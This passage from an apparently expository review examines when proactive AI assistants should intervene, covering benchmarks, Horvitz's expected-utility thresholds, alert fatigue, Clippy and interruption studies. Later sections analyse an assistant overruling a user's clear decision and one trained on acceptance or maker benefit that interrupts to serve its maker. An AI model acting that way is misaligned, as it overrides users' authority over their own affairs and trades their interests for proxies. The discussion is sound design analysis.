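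Real examples helped much more than prompting. Training a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 741 real examples raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 74.0%, while the same number of examples generated by a language model raised it only to 62.1%. Timing may explain part of the difference, since people turned to an AI in bursts with long gaps between them, whereas a language model prompted to imitate them spaced its requests much more evenly.

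The EgoProactive track at the Wearable AI Workshop (2026) tested only whether a system could choose correctly between speaking and staying silent. Its data came from *Plan, Watch, Recover*, by Kundu, Shrivastava and colleagues at Meta (2026). About every eight seconds during a video of someone doing a task, the system had to output "interrupt" or "silent". The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two choices.

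*Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (Umapathi, 2026) reports that the winning entry scored 0.718. An early version that wrote out its decision and its advice together scored 0.45 in development. The score rose to 0.70 when the model answered only yes or no and an adjustable threshold turned the probability of "yes" into a decision. The model also had to see its earlier decisions. Without them, it couldn't tell whether it had already helped, so it interrupted every time.

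Umapathi also trained on labels from two kinds of AI annotator. One read a written account of each video, and the other examined the video itself and recorded periods when it had chosen to stay silent and why. The written accounts produced over four times as many labelled moments, but a small model trained only on those labels did poorly on videos from another collection. The accounts often mentioned things the model couldn't see in its frames, so it learned to guess.

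A current flagship model would probably do better on EgoServe than GPT-5-mini, which dates from 2025. But larger models aren't reliably better at judging when someone needs help. The EgoProactive winner had 4.5 billion parameters and beat entries with 27 and 29 billion, and *EgoPro-Bench* (2026) reports that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones. In *Improving Proactive AI Assistance with Hierarchical Procedural Understanding* (2026), some models tested on EgoProactive data spoke when nobody needed guidance, and others stayed silent when somebody did. Examples of good judgment seem to matter more for this task than general ability.

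### What a good score would mean

The EgoServe benchmark measures how well a system agrees with Gemini 2.5 Pro about when people need help, in cases where two human reviewers also agreed. Gemini proposed 4,038 instances from existing notes on the videos. The reviewers watched each one together and rejected those that were useless, badly timed or based only on speech. Because they decided jointly, there is no record of how often two people would disagree. They didn't look for needs that Gemini had missed, so an assistant that spots one is marked as raising a false alarm. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may favour kinds of help that are easy for a model to think of. The benchmark also leaves out needs that show up only in speech, which makes it a poor guide to devices with microphones.

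The category rule can also penalise an assistant for saying the right thing. In the case of the forgotten pan in (d), "The ring is still on" could be a safety alert, a resource reminder or a task reminder. If the label is "safety alert" and the assistant calls it a task reminder, the benchmark counts both a false alarm and a missed need, even though the user would have heard the right sentence. Gemini also confused the categories, and the reviewers corrected enough cases to raise the number of safety alerts from 195 to 241. Scoring the moment and the category separately would show how much of EgoMemo's 8.0 reflects misjudging when to speak and how much reflects choosing the wrong category.

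EgoProactive has no such categories, but help is needed far more often in its videos than in ordinary life. Interrupting is the right choice in 54.3% of the decisions in the released videos. By contrast, a four-hour evening has 1,800 eight-second segments, and help might be needed in only five of them. A detector that is right 72% of the time, both when help is needed and when it isn't, would catch three or four of the five and interrupt about 500 times for no reason. A quiet evening is probably easier to judge than a tricky assembly task, so there might be far fewer needless interruptions, but the competition's results don't establish how many fewer. Benchmarks should therefore include long stretches in which no help is needed. Of the nine benchmarks compared in *Omni-Life* (2026), only Omni-Life itself has videos in which the assistant should stay silent throughout.

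Recorded videos also can't show whether a beginner would have followed good advice or been annoyed by constant advice. As Kim points out, the learners' actions in EgoVoice's test are already fixed, whatever the model advises. Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026), who tested models on guiding people through tasks, conclude that the application should determine the metrics. For a kitchen assistant, that might mean counting burnt pans and unwanted remarks over a month.

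Few datasets record whether the person wanted the help. *ProactEgoMem* (2026) compares benchmarks for first-person video on features such as memory and type of response, but its table has no column for whether help was wanted. Better designs get their labels from the person concerned. Participants in *Pro²Assist* watched their own recordings afterwards and marked when they had needed assistance. They knew what they had been trying to do, which an outside annotator has to guess, though the recordings total less than two hours. ProAgentBench instead uses whether people asked a chatbot for help, which depends less on memory. But asking doesn't show that they would have liked the chatbot to speak first. This method also counts people who struggled without thinking to ask as not needing help, although an unprompted offer could help them most.

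Coco's week of live use comes closest to measuring whether people welcome help, because they reacted to real offers while working. But *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* points out that dismissing a suggestion doesn't always reflect a lasting preference, nor does accepting one always show that it helped. For example, someone may accept a corrected formula that they would have found in another ten seconds.

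To find out whether users needed help, an assistant has to know what happens without it. With the user's agreement, the laptop agent could delay a random one in five of its offers by two minutes. If users fixed most of those formulas themselves in that time, they hadn't needed the help, however often they accepted it on other occasions, and the agent should wait longer before offering. The pan would have to be an exception, because a fire could start within two minutes.

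## When the expected benefit justifies intervening

An assistant that recognises a need still has to decide whether to intervene, which means saying, showing or doing something without being asked at that moment. Its guess may be wrong, and even good help takes some of the user's attention, so it should intervene only when the expected benefit outweighs these drawbacks. In 1999 Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, published a method for weighing the benefit against the drawbacks, and newer systems still use it.

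### LookOut and the four outcomes

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, illustrates the method with LookOut, a program that watched a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. It worked in three steps:

1. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or make an appointment.
2. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or went ahead.
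3. If it went ahead, it looked for a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct. If it couldn't find a specific time, it showed the most relevant day, week or month.

If the user ignored a question, LookOut apologised and disappeared. It also kept learning from which messages led the user to open the calendar. Horvitz reports some data on timing, but no trial of whether LookOut saved anyone time.

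The choice in the second step depends on how good or bad each possible outcome would be. If the only options are to act or not, there are four outcomes, because the user either wants the help or doesn't. Each gets a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. If $p$ is the probability that the user wants the help, the expected utilities are

$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, unwanted})$$

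$$EU(\text{not act}) = p\,u(\text{not act, wanted}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{not act, unwanted})$$

Let $B$ be the gain from helping when help is wanted, $u(\text{act, wanted}) - u(\text{not act, wanted})$. Let $C$ be the loss from intervening when it isn't, $u(\text{not act, unwanted}) - u(\text{act, unwanted})$. The two options are equally good when $pB = (1-p)C$, which gives the threshold probability

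$$p^* = \frac{C}{B+C}$$

Above $p^*$, intervening has the higher expected value. Only the ratio of $B$ to $C$ matters, so nobody has to measure either on an absolute scale.

In kitchen input (d), the user has left a pan on the heat and walked out. Suppose they have given the assistant permission to turn off a ring without asking. Some invented but plausible utilities might be:

| | The user wants the ring off | The user wants it left on |
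|---|---|---|
| The assistant turns it off and says so | 1 | 0.8 |
| The assistant does nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

The 0.4 stands for a burnt dinner, and the 0.8 for a stock that stops simmering until the user turns the ring back on. So $B$ is 0.6, $C$ is 0.2 and $p^*$ is 0.25. The assistant should turn off the ring even if the user is somewhat more likely than not to have meant to leave it on, because a burnt dinner is three times as bad as an interrupted stock.

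The threshold $p^*$ changes with the circumstances. Horvitz expects an unwanted action to be worse when the user is deeply focused on something else. If that lowers the value of an unwanted action from 0.8 to 0.6, $p^*$ rises to 0.40. If the pan contains hot oil and doing nothing would be disastrous, the value of doing nothing when help is wanted might fall from 0.4 to 0, which would lower $p^*$ to about 0.17.

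### Asking, or waiting to find out more

The assistant could also ask, "The pan's still on. Shall I turn it off?" Suppose asking has a utility of 0.9 if the user wants the ring off, since they have to answer, and 0.95 if they want it left on. The table compares the expected utility of each option at three probabilities.

| Probability that the user wants the ring off | Do nothing | Ask | Turn it off |
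|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Setting the expected utilities equal in pairs gives two thresholds. Asking becomes better than doing nothing at a probability of $0.05/0.55$, or about 0.09, and acting becomes better than asking at $0.15/0.25$, or 0.60. LookOut worked the same way, and its users could enter their own utilities or set the two thresholds directly.

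A growing hazard doesn't necessarily lower both thresholds. If doing nothing when the user wants the ring off has a utility of 0, the assistant should ask once the probability that the user wants it off reaches about 0.05, but it should act without asking only above 0.60. That upper threshold falls only if waiting for an answer is also dangerous. If the delay reduces the utility of asking from 0.9 to 0.7 when the user wants the ring off, the assistant should act without asking above about 0.33.

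A user's deep concentration can rule out asking. Suppose any question does the user a further 0.1 of harm, but the assistant can turn off the ring silently and leave a note. Asking is then never the best option, and the assistant again needs only a single threshold of 0.25.

Doing nothing now also leaves the assistant free to act later. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey that extends Horvitz's model, compares the best intervention available now with staying silent and keeping the option to intervene later. Suppose the probability that the user wants the ring off is 0.5, and one more minute would show whether they are coming back. If the delay reduces the utility by 0.05 when they do want it off, waiting has an expected utility of 0.975, compared with 0.925 for asking. Horvitz's *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* also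 suggests that an assistant consider pausing to gather more information from its sensors or the user.

### Twenty needs in 7,200 decisions

The probability used in these calculations has to reflect how rarely people need help. An assistant that decides every eight seconds whether to intervene makes 7,200 decisions in a 16-hour day. Suppose the user needs help at 20 of those moments, and the assistant detects 90% of the needs and raises a false alarm at only 1% of the other moments, which is much better than the systems tested on EgoServe. It would still make about 18 warranted interventions and 72 unwarranted ones.

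When this assistant detects a need, then, it has only a 20% chance of being right, which is below the 0.25 threshold. If every intervention had the same utilities as turning off the ring, the day's benefits would total $18 \times 0.6 = 10.8$ and the losses $72 \times 0.2 = 14.4$, so the user would be better off with the assistant switched off. To break even, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.75%.

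Asking first would turn the loss into a net benefit of 5.4, because the 18 useful questions would each add 0.5 and the 72 needless ones would each subtract 0.05. But the user would have to answer a question about every 11 minutes, all day, and most people would mind the later questions more than the early ones. A real assistant could ask fewer questions by treating repeated alarms about the same pan as one.

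Developers can easily miss this problem if they train a detector on equal numbers of cases that do and don't call for help. LookOut's classifier started with 500 messages of each kind. If only one in 20 messages in a real inbox were about a meeting, a message that such a classifier scored at 50% would have about a 5% chance of being about one, unless the developers corrected for the difference in proportions.

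### What repeated false alarms do to people

Hospitals have decades of experience with software that interrupts people to warn them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* counted 7,098 drug interaction warnings at one hospital and found that clinicians overrode 92% of them, meaning they went ahead despite the warning. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, override rates for such warnings ranged from 49% to 96% across healthcare systems, with a median of 87%.

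A high override rate doesn't show that the alerts are useless. If preventing a dangerous prescription mattered 20 times as much as avoiding a needless alert, alerts would be justified when they were right more than about 5% of the time, so a system that was right 8% of the time would be worth having. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care, since the alert may be a duplicate or the clinician may already know about an exception.

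The calculation assumes that people read each alert, but there is evidence that they start to ignore alerts after seeing many that did not matter, a tendency called alert fatigue. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. In a British study reviewed in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than ten. That study relied on nurses' own reports at one point in time, so busier wards could explain some of the difference. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that overriding alerts can become a habit, causing clinicians to miss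 the ones that matter.

Laboratory experiments separate the effect of false alarms from the other pressures of a hospital ward. In 1995 Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students responded at a rate that roughly matched the share of genuine alarms. This is a poor strategy if they can't tell which alarms are real, because they will ignore some real ones at random. In 2007 Dixon, Wickens and McCarley compared an aid that raised false alarms with one that missed problems. The false alarms did more harm to overall performance. They made people less willing to respond to warnings and to trust the system when it was silent, whereas misses seemed to affect only people's trust in the system when it was silent.

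A user who has stopped complaining about alerts may no longer rely on them. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them. The same clinician thought doctors would appreciate a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. Sending fewer alerts can help. One medical centre found that 92% of its 48 alerts per admission were clinically insignificant, and a redesign cut the number by 75% and improved acceptance.

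### Microsoft's Office Assistant

The best-known unwanted assistant is Clippy, the animated paper clip that was the default character of the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office 97. Microsoft wanted to give everyone the kind of help they would get from a colleague who knew the software. According to *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, from former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky's memoir *Hardcore Software*, the company tested the feature more intensively than any before it, in several countries, and often heard praise. But technically skilled users tended to want to turn it off at once.

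Sinofsky identifies one main mistake. When someone started a new Word document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return, the character remarked that they seemed to be writing a letter. If they accepted its help, it opened a complicated series of options that mostly went unused.

The assistant was probably right about the letter, so a more accurate guess wouldn't have solved the problem. *PRISM* (2026) describes an agent whose threshold takes account of the difference between accepting help and needing it. It compares the expected cost of a false alarm with the expected cost of missed help, and the comparison implies that the agent should intervene when

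$$p_{\text{accept}} > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + p_{\text{need}}\,C_{FN}}$$

where $C_{FA}$ is the cost of a false alarm, $C_{FN}$ is the cost of failing to help, and the two probabilities are that the user would accept help and that they need it. Suppose the costs are 0.2 and 0.6, as for the pan, but only 5% of people who type "Dear" need help with a letter. The assistant should then speak only if it is at least 87% sure that the user would accept. If everyone needed help, the threshold would be 25%, the same as in Horvitz's model.

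*Lumiere Project* describes a more cautious prototype that Horvitz had worked on. It used a probabilistic model to estimate from people's actions what help they needed and whether they would mind an interruption. It offered help in a small window that closed by itself, and a "volume control" let the user choose how often it interrupted. Office 97 used the probabilistic model only when someone asked for help, and relied on simple rules to decide when the character should volunteer a tip. Horvitz's team worried that using rules this way would be distracting.

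Sinofsky objects to researchers who later blamed Microsoft for using too little of their technology, since the feature was as much their work as the Office team's. He says the artificial intelligence was inadequate because Office had too many commands and too many possible moments to intervene. Both accounts could be right. Clippy's failure doesn't count against Horvitz's threshold, because the product never used it to decide when to interrupt, but it does show that people who like a character during a short test may not like it after repeated use. Fortune (2016) reports that Microsoft disabled the assistant by default in 2001, and a Microsoft Research page for *Intelligent Failures* (2020) describes it as "often hated" during its ten years in the product.

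### Benefit and annoyance in coding and writing assistants

Recent experiments have measured whether people like proactive help and whether it improves their work. In *Need Help?* (2024), 65 students wrote code for 20 minutes with an ordinary chatbot and for 20 minutes with one of three versions of an assistant that also volunteered suggestions.

| Version | Increase in tests passed compared with the chatbot | Share who preferred it to the chatbot |
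|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions, with a preview of the changes | 12% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 12% | 47% |

The third version waited 5 seconds between suggestions instead of 20, showed five at once instead of three, and had less guidance about what to suggest. Students who used it improved about as much as those who could preview changes, but fewer than half preferred it to the chatbot. A company that measured only the students' output would have missed their preferences. The ordinary chatbot couldn't see the students' code, though, so part of the improvement may have come from the assistant's access to the code rather than from its making suggestions without being asked.

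Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, found a similar tradeoff with 18 programmers. A proactive agent made them more efficient than one that waited for prompts, but it also disrupted their work. Showing where the agent was working and what it was doing reduced the disruption, which suggests that designers can make interventions less disruptive without making them less frequent.

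Professionals had more mixed reactions in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a five-day study in which 15 developers did their normal work while an assistant offered to improve their code. They engaged with just under half of its 229 offers. Afterwards, 66% said it helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% considered its suggestions reliable. One found dismissing the dialog annoying, while another wanted a review after every commit, when a developer saves a finished piece of work. Developers engaged with 52% of offers made after a commit, compared with 31% of those made just after they had declined an AI edit.

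How much an unwanted suggestion disrupts someone depends a lot on its form. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study in which programmers rejected about 70% of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a tool that proposes code as they type. A 30% acceptance rate would be very poor for an assistant that spoke each suggestion aloud, but it may be good enough for grey text that a programmer can ignore by continuing to type.

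Writers disagree even more about what counts as help. *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) compared an assistant that offered story ideas after 20 seconds of inactivity with one that waited for prompts. The 11 participants in this comparison rated the proactive assistant higher for expressiveness, but most other ratings showed no significant difference. One participant called the assistant "meddlesome" when it acted on its own, yet liked knowing it was thinking in the background. Another welcomed help with phrasing but felt that uninvited thematic ideas invaded their territory. An assistant could therefore need different thresholds for suggesting wording and themes to the same writer.

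*Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) describes an assistant that people could set up themselves. Over a week, 16 employees of a software company created "partners" for jobs such as finding evidence or raising objections, and chose when each could appear. A partner first appeared as a small tag that faded after 15 seconds if the writer ignored it. Satisfaction averaged 8.16 out of 10 and rose over the week. The study had no comparison group and everyone already used AI for writing, so the result doesn't prove that choosing the settings made people happier. But the rise is encouraging, because annoyance at repeated interruptions would have lowered satisfaction.

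### Can anyone know the utilities?

Horvitz's method requires putting numbers on outcomes that people find hard to judge. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of imaginary emails and chose which one they would rather have AI help them draft. The effort of writing the email affected their choices most and urgency had no effect, yet they ranked urgency first when asked what had driven their choices. A rule based on their behaviour predicted 61.3% of their choices, a rule that gave every factor equal weight predicted 58.9%, and a rule based on their stated priorities predicted 57.7%.

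These results are a good reason not to set utilities with a questionnaire, but even the best rule was only slightly more accurate than always guessing the more common answer, which was right 55.2% of the time. The participants also chose between imaginary emails, so they never experienced an interruption.

One reply is that rough numbers are often enough. If $C$ is 0.2 and $B$ is between 0.4 and 0.8, the threshold lies between 0.20 and 0.33. Wherever it falls in that range, an assistant will intervene if it puts the probability at 0.70 and won't if it puts it at 0.05. Precision matters only near the threshold, where by definition a mistake does little harm on average.

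Software can also learn the utilities over time. Hui and Boutilier (2006) designed a help system for text editing that inferred people's lasting traits and current state from their behaviour, then estimated how useful each kind of help would be. A volume control is simpler, and people adjust it after experiencing the interruptions, so they don't have to predict their own preferences.

No single threshold can cover every action an assistant might take. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of two agents that are equally likely to make a mistake, where one might open the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, and the other might email the wrong person. Intervention is justified at a much lower probability of error in the second case, so the assistant needs at least a rough idea of how harmful a mistake would be for each kind of action.

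### Interruptions add up

The basic model judges each intervention on its own, but research on alarms shows that a needless warning can make the user ignore a real one later. Suppose each unwanted intervention creates a 10% chance that the user will ignore a later reminder worth 0.6. This adds 0.06 to the harm of the unwanted intervention and raises the threshold for the pan from 0.25 to about 0.30.

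Designers can deal with this by charging a price for every interruption, useful or not. If the price is $k$, the threshold becomes

$$p^* = \frac{C+k}{B+C}$$

With a penalty of 0.2, the threshold for the pan doubles to 0.50. Tang and colleagues derive such penalties from a budget, which is a limit on the total interruption, questioning or loss of privacy the user should have to bear. A tighter budget raises the penalty, so the assistant interrupts only when that would do the most good.

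*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) applies this idea to agents that can question the user while carrying out a task. The agent may ask up to a fixed number of questions, and its score is its reward for the task minus a penalty for taking up the user's attention. The penalty is larger for questions whose answers are unlikely to be useful, so an agent can't score well just by asking few questions if they are pointless.

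An interruption budget needs exceptions. If an assistant has used up its ten interruptions by late afternoon, it should still be able to mention a pan left on the heat at six. It would be better to require a greater expected benefit for each interruption as the budget runs out, so that a serious enough danger could still justify one.

### When the maker's interests differ from the user's

The formula gives the user's best threshold only if the utilities are the user's own. A company may benefit from an interruption that its customer doesn't want, for instance because usage figures impress investors or a suggestion leads to a sale. If the company counts a benefit $m$ to itself from every intervention, its threshold is

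$$p^* = \frac{C-m}{B+C}$$

In the pan example, a company that gained only 0.15 from each intervention would lower the threshold from 0.25 to about 0.06. If $m$ were larger than $C$, the assistant would intervene no matter how unlikely the user was to want help. Fear of blame, as well as greed, can lower the threshold. For example, the supplier of a hospital system may expect more blame for one missing alert than for a thousand needless ones.

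Companies have a reason to limit interruptions, since it's bad for business to annoy customers, but that pressure can take years to work. Microsoft took about four years to turn Clippy off by default, even though Office users could switch the assistant off themselves. The pressure is weaker when the person being interrupted isn't the customer, as with a nurse whose hospital chose the software.

Even a well-meaning company can adopt the wrong goal by training its assistant on what is easy to measure. Tang and colleagues warn against automatically maximising acceptance, engagement or trust. An assistant rewarded when people accept its offers will learn to suggest things they readily agree to, such as reordering milk they were about to buy anyway.

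Users would be better protected if they could set the threshold themselves, as in LookOut, and see how many of the assistant's interventions they had dismissed. An independent tester could check whether the assistant interrupts more often when its maker stands to gain. If the probability threshold is much lower for offering to reorder groceries than for offering a free recipe, the maker's interests are probably influencing it.

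### Is autonomy just another cost?

In Horvitz's model, unwanted help lowers a utility, and a large enough benefit can make up for it. This leads to an objection:

1. The model recommends any action whose expected benefit is greater than its expected cost.
2. If overruling the user counts only as a cost, a large enough benefit outweighs it.
3. So the model will sometimes recommend overruling a competent adult's clear decision about their own affairs.

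Suppose the user has told the assistant to leave the stock on the heat, and the assistant calculates that the stock will almost certainly burn. Turning off the heat may well save dinner, but the user is entitled to decide what happens to their own dinner. Many people would object to being overruled even if the assistant turned out to be right.

A large penalty for overruling the user would not fix the model. Any finite penalty can be outweighed, and an infinite one would forbid every action with the slightest chance of overruling someone, including turning off a ring that the user has almost certainly forgotten. Tang and colleagues have a better solution. The assistant first removes every action the user hasn't authorised and any with too high a risk of severe harm, then compares the expected utilities of the rest. In the stock example, it could say, "The stock's nearly dry. Do you still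 want it on?" but could not adjust the hob.

This answers the objection about overruling people, but help that someone has permitted can still gradually take over their work. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) argues that uninvited suggestions shift control from the writer to the system, and recommends that writing tools normally wait for a request. Its evaluation can't show whether waiting helps, because it tested only requested suggestions, and writers still felt less ownership with them than when they wrote unaided. Yoshida and colleagues compared the two approaches and found no significant loss of ownership from proactive suggestions, though with only 11 people they could easily have missed a modest one. Some of the programmers Pu and colleagues studied worried that they no longer understood their own code well enough to maintain it.

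The model can include such long-term effects if someone estimates them. Tang and colleagues add a term for long-term benefits but count only those the user endorses. So with the spreadsheet in (e), the assistant shouldn't decide for itself that the user ought to be learning. It can ask once, at a quiet moment, whether the user wants answers or hints, and use the reply to set the value of helping from then on.

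## Choosing the moment and form of an interruption

To ask a question at a quiet moment, an assistant needs some way to recognise one. An interruption makes a person leave an unfinished activity for another. Interruptibility is how little an interruption would disrupt that person at a given moment. It tends to be high at a breakpoint, a boundary between two units of a task, such as after chopping the onions and before turning on the stove, or after sending an email. Some interventions, such as silently moving a reminder in the calendar, interrupt nobody, because the user finds out whenever they next look.

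### Why it takes time to pick up the thread

People who break off a task have to remember what they were about to do. Psychologists often assumed that the mind keeps unfinished goals in a special store, stacked so that the last one set aside is the first to come back. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argue that goals are ordinary memories that fade and compete, and that the most active one directs what a person does. In their model, a goal's basic level of activation is

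$$m = \ln\frac{n}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $n$ is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind and $T$ is the time since they formed it. If a cook has thought "salt the water" four times in four seconds, $m$ is 0.69. After a 32-second interruption in which the cook doesn't think of it again, $m$ is −0.41, and the goals from the interruption are fresher. The cook then needs a cue, such as the salt next to the pan, to bring the goal back. The cue works only if the cook linked it to the goal before turning away and can still see it afterwards.

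On this account, an interruption at a breakpoint should do less harm because the person has less to remember. If the interruption comes in the middle of a step, a short warning beforehand should help because it gives the person time to note where they are.

In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton tested the value of warning people before an interruption. They had 96 students plan attacks with simulated tanks, and the computer interrupted them 30 times with a radar task lasting 30 to 45 seconds. A symbol warned the students two, four, six or eight seconds beforehand, depending on their group. During the warning, half of each group could still see the planning screen and half saw a blank one. After an interruption, students took 3.8 seconds to make their next move, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between moves.

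Seeing the screen made no difference with a two- or four-second warning, and a statistically reliable difference only with an eight-second one. Even that result is shaky, because the gap seems to have opened when students with a blank screen got slower, while the others got no faster. The effect also fell just short of significance when the researchers combined all four groups.

Other experiments support the theory more clearly. In *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*, Hodgetts and Jones found that people solving a puzzle took longer to resume after longer or more complex interruptions. Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) found the same for interruptions of up to a minute in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*. In further experiments, Hodgetts and Jones found that people resumed sooner when they had a chance to prepare, and that changing the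 visual cues after the interruption made it harder to resume. An assistant that puts a message on a laptop should therefore avoid covering or rearranging what the user was working on.

People sometimes never resume an interrupted task. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, describes an airline crew in Detroit who stopped their preflight checklist to take instructions from air traffic control. They never returned to it, took off with the flaps in the wrong position, and crashed. McFarlane also cites a 1989 study by Gillie and Broadbent in which reviewing a task before an interruption didn't necessarily help people recover it, so warning people before interrupting them may not help them resume.

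### Interrupting between tasks

In 2006 Bailey and Konstan gave 50 people ordinary computer tasks and interrupted them with smaller ones. When the smaller tasks arrived in the middle of a main task rather than between two main tasks, people took 3% to 27% longer over the main tasks, made twice as many errors, and felt 31% to 106% more annoyed.

Iqbal and Bailey built software based on this finding in 2008. Observers marked the breakpoints in recordings of computer work, and Iqbal and Bailey trained statistical models to predict them from what people did on the screen. The models detected breakpoints reasonably well but were poor at distinguishing major ones from minor ones. When the system held notifications until a breakpoint, users were less frustrated and reacted faster than when notifications appeared immediately.

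The best breakpoint for a message relevant to the current task was a small break within that task, while the best one for general news was a switch to another activity. This suggests that the agent in (e) should make its offer about the failing formula just after the user has tried a new version, because the offer is not much use once the user closes the spreadsheet.

### Faster work, more stress

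Other studies have found little or no loss of performance. Also in 2008, Mark, Gudith and Klocke asked 48 people to answer a set of office emails and interrupted some of the work with phone calls and instant messages. Not counting the time spent on the interruptions, people finished in 20 to 21 minutes when interrupted and about 23 minutes when left alone, with no difference in quality. But they reported more stress, frustration, time pressure and effort when interrupted. Interruptions on the same topic as the emails had the same effects as interruptions on other topics.

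Altmann and Trafton suggest two reasons why study results differ. First, people can make up for lost seconds by working harder, so a disruption may not show up in total working time, though it does in the time until the next action. Second, simple or routine work leaves people less to remember.

An assistant shouldn't count on the user to remember what it interrupted. Bluma Zeigarnik reported in 1927 that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones, but McFarlane noted in 2002 that later results were inconsistent. A 2025 meta-analysis by Ghibellini and Meier found no general memory advantage, although people did tend to return to unfinished tasks.

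### Estimating interruptibility from simple sensors

People can often tell at a glance whether a colleague is busy. In 2005, Fogarty and colleagues tested whether simple sensors could do as well. They recorded four office workers for about 600 hours and occasionally asked them to rate how interruptible they were. People then reviewed the recordings and noted what basic sensors would have detected, such as talking, typing or phone use.

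Models based on these notes recognised the least interruptible moments with about 80% accuracy. People who watched clips of the same moments were about 77% accurate, and always giving the more common answer would have been 68% accurate. The most useful single clue was whether anyone was talking. A later study with real sensors and more office workers had similar results.

A home is less predictable than an office. In 2020 Cha and colleagues put smart speakers in student rooms and had them ask 40 residents whether it was a good time to talk. The roughly 3,500 answers depended on how busy the students were, their mood, whether they were moving around and who else was there. They also depended on whether the student's activity already required listening or speaking, which is a serious problem for an assistant that can only speak.

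### Holding back phone notifications

Field trials suggest that delivering messages in batches can help, within limits. In 2019, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues randomly assigned 237 people to get their phone notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. People who received three batches a day felt more attentive, less stressed and more in control of their phones than those who got notifications as usual. People who received none saw few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something.

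In 2017, Okoshi and colleagues reported a three-week trial with more than 680,000 users of Yahoo! Japan's Android app. Holding each alert until the phone's sensor data suggested an interruptible moment cut response times by about half. But a quick response doesn't prove that someone wanted the alert, since a person with a free moment and a phone in their hand may open almost anything.

The evidence is mixed on whether handling email in batches reduces stress. In a 2015 experiment by Kushlev and Dunn, 124 adults felt less stressed during a week when they were told to check email only three times a day. In a 2016 study, Mark and colleagues observed the existing habits of 40 office workers for 12 working days, using software and body sensors, and found no evidence that those who batched their email were less stressed. The experiment is somewhat better evidence of what batching does, since people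 who already batch their email may do so because they have more of it.

### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

McFarlane distinguished four methods of interruption and compared them in an experiment with 36 people. Participants played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building, and each jumper had to bounce three times to reach safety. The interruptions were small puzzles in which players matched shapes or colours. Each four-and-a-half-minute trial had 59 jumpers and 80 puzzles, and the game kept running, hidden from view, while the player did a puzzle.

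| Method | How it worked in the game | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The puzzle replaced the game at once | Players did the puzzles promptly | More puzzle errors and the most switching |
| Negotiated | A brief flash announced the puzzle, and the player chose when to do it | Players saved the most jumpers | Players did puzzles late or left them undone |
| Mediated | Software held puzzles until few jumpers were on screen | Players completed most puzzles and moved efficiently in the game | Players found the interruptions hard to predict |
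| Scheduled | Waiting puzzles appeared together every 25 seconds | The fewest switches | Players saved the fewest jumpers, and did puzzles late or left them undone |

McFarlane concludes that negotiation is generally the best choice, but that immediate interruption is better when small delays matter a great deal. Mediation might do better today, because McFarlane's software only counted jumpers and gave players no sign that a puzzle was waiting. But a mediator also adds work, because someone has to supervise it.

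Of the 36 participants, 17 preferred negotiation, seven mediation, six immediate interruption and five scheduling, though nine ranked negotiation third or last. How participants described their skills before the experiment didn't predict how well they did, but they tended to play best with the method they preferred after trying all four. An assistant could therefore let its users try several methods for a few days before choosing one.

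The game was artificial and couldn't pause, so it models air traffic control better than cooking. Still, the methods suit different kinds of message. Immediate interruption suits messages that will be worthless within seconds, and scheduling suits frequent messages with no deadline, such as suggestions for the shopping list. Mediation suits messages that can wait for a breakpoint the software can detect reliably. Negotiation works for most of the rest, as long as the user can notice a signal without having to respond.

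### The moved meeting

In kitchen input (f), a notice that a meeting has moved arrives during a call. Suppose it is 7:00 p.m. and the call should end at about 7:30. The right choice depends mostly on whether the meeting is now tomorrow morning or at 7:45 tonight.

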